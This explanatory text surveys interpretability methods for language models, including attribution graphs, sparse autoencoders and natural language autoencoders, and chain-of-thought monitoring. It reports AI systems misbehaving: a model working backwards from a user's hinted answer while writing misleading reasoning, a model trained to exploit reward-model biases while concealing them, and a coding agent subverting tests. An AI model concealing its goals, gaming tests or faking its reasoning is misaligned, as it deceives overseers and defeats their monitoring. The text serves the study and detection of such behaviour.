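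## Explanations of language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. An attribution map can score the tokens of a prompt as it does pixels, and the question-answering trials with BERT used such maps. If a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the map might show that "Dallas" and "capital" mattered. It can't show whether the model first linked Dallas to Texas. To find intermediate steps like that, researchers attribute the output to the model's internal parts.

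### From words to internal features

Individual neurons are poor candidates for those parts, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations. An activation $a$ is a list of numbers that describes the state of the computation at one layer, and the autoencoder rebuilds it from a few pieces:

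$$a \approx \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

The directions $d_i$ come from a large learned dictionary, and a penalty keeps nearly all the strengths $z_i$ at zero. Each direction is called a feature, or sometimes a latent. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, this training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a feature need not make sense to a person. People then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. They usually test a name by checking whether it predicts where the feature is active, so a name can pass even if it describes something merely correlated with the feature's real role.

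The most direct way to measure a feature's contribution is to replace its value and run the model again. The new value can be an average (ablation) or can come from a run on another prompt (activation patching). Either way, each feature needs its own run. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically work with two million features, so they estimate the effect from a gradient. Applied to patching, this shortcut is known as attribution patching. For ablation, let $L$ be a loss that is low when the model finds a given completion likely, $g$ its gradient with respect to the activation, and $\bar a$ the average activation. The score of feature $i$ is

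$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar a) \cdot d_i\big),$$

the estimated rise in the loss if the feature went back to its average.

A feature's score is its gradient multiplied by its distance from a baseline, here the feature's average minus its value. A feature with a gradient of −0.5 that is 3 above its average therefore scores 1.5. A feature with a gradient of −2 that is exactly at its average scores 0, because it didn't push the model towards this completion, although it could have. Like the pixel version, the formula fails where the function levels off. Its advantage over pixel scores is that the same features occur in every prompt, so a developer can average their scores over many prompts to reduce noise.

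### Debugging two misbehaving models

Dupre la Tour and Mossing, at OpenAI, tried this on two models with known faults. The first had been trained on inaccurate health advice and then misbehaved on unrelated subjects too, which is called emergent misalignment. They collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one acceptable and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. For each feature, they averaged how much higher its score was for the misaligned answer than for the acceptable one, and kept the 100 features with the largest averages.

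They tested these features by steering, which means adding or subtracting a feature's direction while the model generates text, and used GPT-5 to grade the answers. Suppressing many of the features made the faulty model less misaligned, and activating many of them made a separate, well-behaved model misaligned.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier OpenAI paper, compared a model's features before and after the harmful training. That method needs two closely related models, and a feature can become more active without causing the misalignment. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used this method and attribution to choose 100 features each. The features chosen by attribution included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

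The second model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The feature that ranked first across 148 pairs of answers was the same one as in the first case. Activating it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than activating any other feature on either list. Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it "provocative" because it promotes words such as "outrage" and is most active on heated political writing.

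The 53% and 40% figures come from adding the feature to a model without the fault, so they show what the feature can cause but not how much of the original fault it caused. Suppressing the feature in the faulty model comes closer to measuring that. The two tests can give different results, as OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found for features that had become less active in misaligned models. Reactivating some of them repaired the models, but suppressing many of the same features in the original model did little to make it misaligned. The two cases may also match partly because the graders penalised an extreme tone in both.

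### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how one leads to another. For that, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed attribution graphs at Anthropic. They build one as follows:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers, which process information at one token at a time.
2. They substitute the transcoder for those layers. For the prompt under study, they add back whatever it got wrong as unexplained "error nodes". They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens the model draws on.
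3. They score the link from an earlier feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ as $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, the activity of $s$ multiplied by the weight of the connection. With attention frozen, the links into a feature add up exactly to its input.
4. They remove the least influential parts. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour.
5. They group related features, label the groups, and test the resulting story by changing those features in the original model.

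The last step is essential because the graph describes the substitute rather than the original model. Without the error nodes and the frozen attention, the best substitute for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, all of which the original got right without being very confident. With these corrections, the outputs match exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

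In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. On the Dallas prompt, the graph ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which is strong evidence that the original answer went through Texas. The graph also contained direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

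Another graph exposed a misleading chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The user asked the model to multiply cos(23423) by 5 and said that they had worked out the answer by hand as 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly, but it wrote 0.8. The graph traced the 0.8 back to the user's 4 and the 5, which suggests that the model had worked backwards from the hint. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. On a problem with a square root that the model could calculate, a false hint did not change the answer. A developer could run this test without a graph by changing the hint and reading the result.

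### A model with a hidden goal

The case closest to an audit used a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One of these was a supposed bias toward poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented the biases. It was active in all 100 short chats they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the chat format. They then suppressed this feature and several related ones.

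| Behaviour | Before | With the features suppressed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds a verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
| Advises calling 9-1-1 after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Advises voting after the same question | 56% | 0% |

The last two rows rest on 50 sampled answers each time, but the changes are far too large to be due to chance.

An intervention can change a model's answer without revealing the main reason for it. In another example, the model was asked for the best soup ingredient in one word and answered "Chocolate", another of its trained biases. According to the graph, the bias features contributed only weakly to this answer, and features for ordinary recipes contributed most. Yet steering against the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables".

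The model's hidden goal was a planted fault, so the researchers knew what they were looking for. In ordinary use, Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as successes that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs often fell short on attention, because the method holds attention patterns fixed and so can't show why the model drew on one token rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to cover this.

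A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose an audit would reveal a hidden goal 25% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A developer who thought a hidden goal was 50% likely should lower that estimate only to 43% after a clean audit. The example takes its 25% from the success rate on prompts, which is not a detection rate, but Lindsey and colleagues also conclude that failing to find a problem would justify only a very modest update.

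### Descriptions that identify a state without explaining it

Reading graphs takes many hours of expert work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a quicker method in 2026, the natural language autoencoder, which Šekrst and Geld examine in detail. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a short description in English. A second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation $\hat h$. Training reduces the squared distance between the two, and the developers report the fraction of variance explained,

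$$1 - \frac{E\,\|h - \hat h\|^2}{E\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. For three Claude models, the scores were about 0.6 to 0.8.

The method helped developers find a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes switched language. The descriptions identified an English-speaking user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. This led the developers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. These examples are evidence of a fault even if the descriptions were inaccurate.

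Šekrst and Geld object to treating a good reconstruction score as evidence that a description is true. They consider a description which says that the state responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. Replacing the second with a false claim, for example that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words moved the reconstructed activation. The formula compares the activation $h$ with its reconstruction $\hat h$, and no term compares the description with what $h$ does in the model.

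This seems right about the score, but it doesn't settle how often high-scoring descriptions are false. True statements about a state's purpose might help the reconstructor on average, in which case training would favour them. The best evidence comes from the developers, who deleted single claims from descriptions and measured the rise in error. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, but the trend was noisy, and every claim they deleted was about the input text rather than what the model was doing. The rate of invented claims also stayed flat during training. So training seems to favour true claims only weakly, even when anyone can check them against the prompt.

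Readers may not notice when a description is wrong, because the descriptions are always fluent. The developers first trained the verbaliser on summaries written by Claude and then penalised it for drifting from that style. Without those measures, the verbaliser could have learned a code that only the reconstructor could decode. The fluency of the descriptions therefore comes from this training and is not evidence that they are accurate.

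Interventions can settle some of these questions. In one case, the descriptions indicated that the model planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The developers changed the word to "mouse", passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld suggest doing the same for claims about purpose. If editing the claim barely changes the reconstruction, the score was never evidence for the claim. Otherwise, the developer can steer the model with the difference and check whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

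A label can remain in doubt even after a successful intervention. The developers also used descriptions to measure whether a model believes it is being tested. As expected, the measure fell when they made prompts more realistic and rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way. The same doubt applies to the name "provocative" for OpenAI's feature, since steering confirms a direction's effect but readers must still decide what to call it.

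### Many explanations for one small network

Readers of a graph or a description may assume that the model has one true explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They listed every circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and ran each one with the rest removed.

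They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's steps when the researchers swapped in values from other inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places in total.

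A single neuron can have two interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if we count anything above 0.5 as true, and an AND gate if we count only values above 1.5. The rest of the circuit may rule out one interpretation, but redundancy can leave both possible. If the network has two such neurons and a third that is active only when both inputs are true, either of the first two can be labeled the OR gate and the other an AND gate, and the labels predict the output correctly both ways.

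The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in just its last few layers.

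None of these was a language model, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might shrink in larger models, though they see no reason to assume so. Many of the alternatives may also differ only in trivial ways, such as one extra neuron. But two quite different algorithms passed a strict causal test in the same network, so passing such a test doesn't rule out a different algorithm. Researchers also choose what form an explanation takes, and circuits are only one option. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that earlier researchers described some networks as machines that move between a fixed set of states.

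This creates a version of X-hacking in which a researcher searches among the explanations of a single model and publishes the most sensible one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit equally well. Nobody can list that set for a large language model, but researchers can at least report which rival explanations they tested and which they didn't.

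### Comparing a finding with random networks

The weight-randomisation check for saliency maps has a counterpart for language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a small demonstration with a BERT model whose weights were all random. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at least before correction for multiple tests. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, also predicted the sentiment better than one would expect from a network that had learned nothing.

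The probe's success is less mysterious than it sounds. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a classifier can learn that the activation for "awful" tends to go with bad reviews. The learning happens in the probe. To find out how much the language model contributes, the paper recommends running the same analysis on $B$ randomised copies and calculating

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

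With 20 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or 0.048. Suppose a probe is right 75% of the time on the trained model and 70% on random copies, and guessing would give 50%. Then only five of the 25 percentage points above guessing are due to what the model learned. When the paper applied its test to probes, some apparent discoveries disappeared and the remaining effects shrank substantially.

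As with saliency maps, an explanation can pass the test and still be wrong, because rival explanations of the same trained network could all pass it.

### When explanations become a training signal

A chain of thought can help diagnose a model's failures. OpenAI had a monitoring model read the reasoning of a coding agent that was asked to make a set of software tests pass. The monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert the tests. This works because the agent writes about what it is doing, but it may stop doing so if training rewards reasoning that looks good.

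If a grader lowers the reward whenever a model's reasoning mentions a trick, the model can earn more either by giving up the trick or by not mentioning it. The hidden-goal model is a measured example of the second. Its training penalised any reference to the reward models' biases, and it kept trying to satisfy them while concealing this when asked. Marks and colleagues designed the training to produce this result, so it shows that the outcome is possible, but not how often it happens by accident.

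Developers are aware of the risk. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI states that its practice is not to show chains of thought to automated graders during reinforcement learning, but such a rule has proved difficult to keep. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses cases in which OpenAI's graders were given them anyway. Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which found little cause for concern in these incidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for its Mythos model. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

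Whether exposure made the reasoning less honest depends on whether the rewards varied with what the model wrote, and by how much. The number of runs the monitor flags isn't enough to show whether honesty declined. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs involve cheating and the monitor flags 90 of them. After further training, it flags nine. There may now be only ten cheating runs, of which the monitor still catches 90%, or there may still be 100, of which it catches 9%. To tell which, a developer needs to check what share the monitor catches of the runs where other evidence, such as altered test files, reveals cheating.

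Even without rewarding reassuring explanations during training, a developer can weaken the evidence they provide by comparing checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and keeping the one with the most reassuring reasoning or features. None of the language-model studies above chose checkpoints this way and then tested them. The reasons to expect a problem are the arithmetic of selection and the experiments with image and tabular models, where plausible explanations did not reliably identify the better model. The effect may well be smaller here, because choosing one of eight checkpoints selects for reassuring reasoning far less strongly than a reward applied throughout training. The developer can avoid most of the problem with little extra work by keeping one kind of explanation out of both training and selection and looking at it only after choosing.
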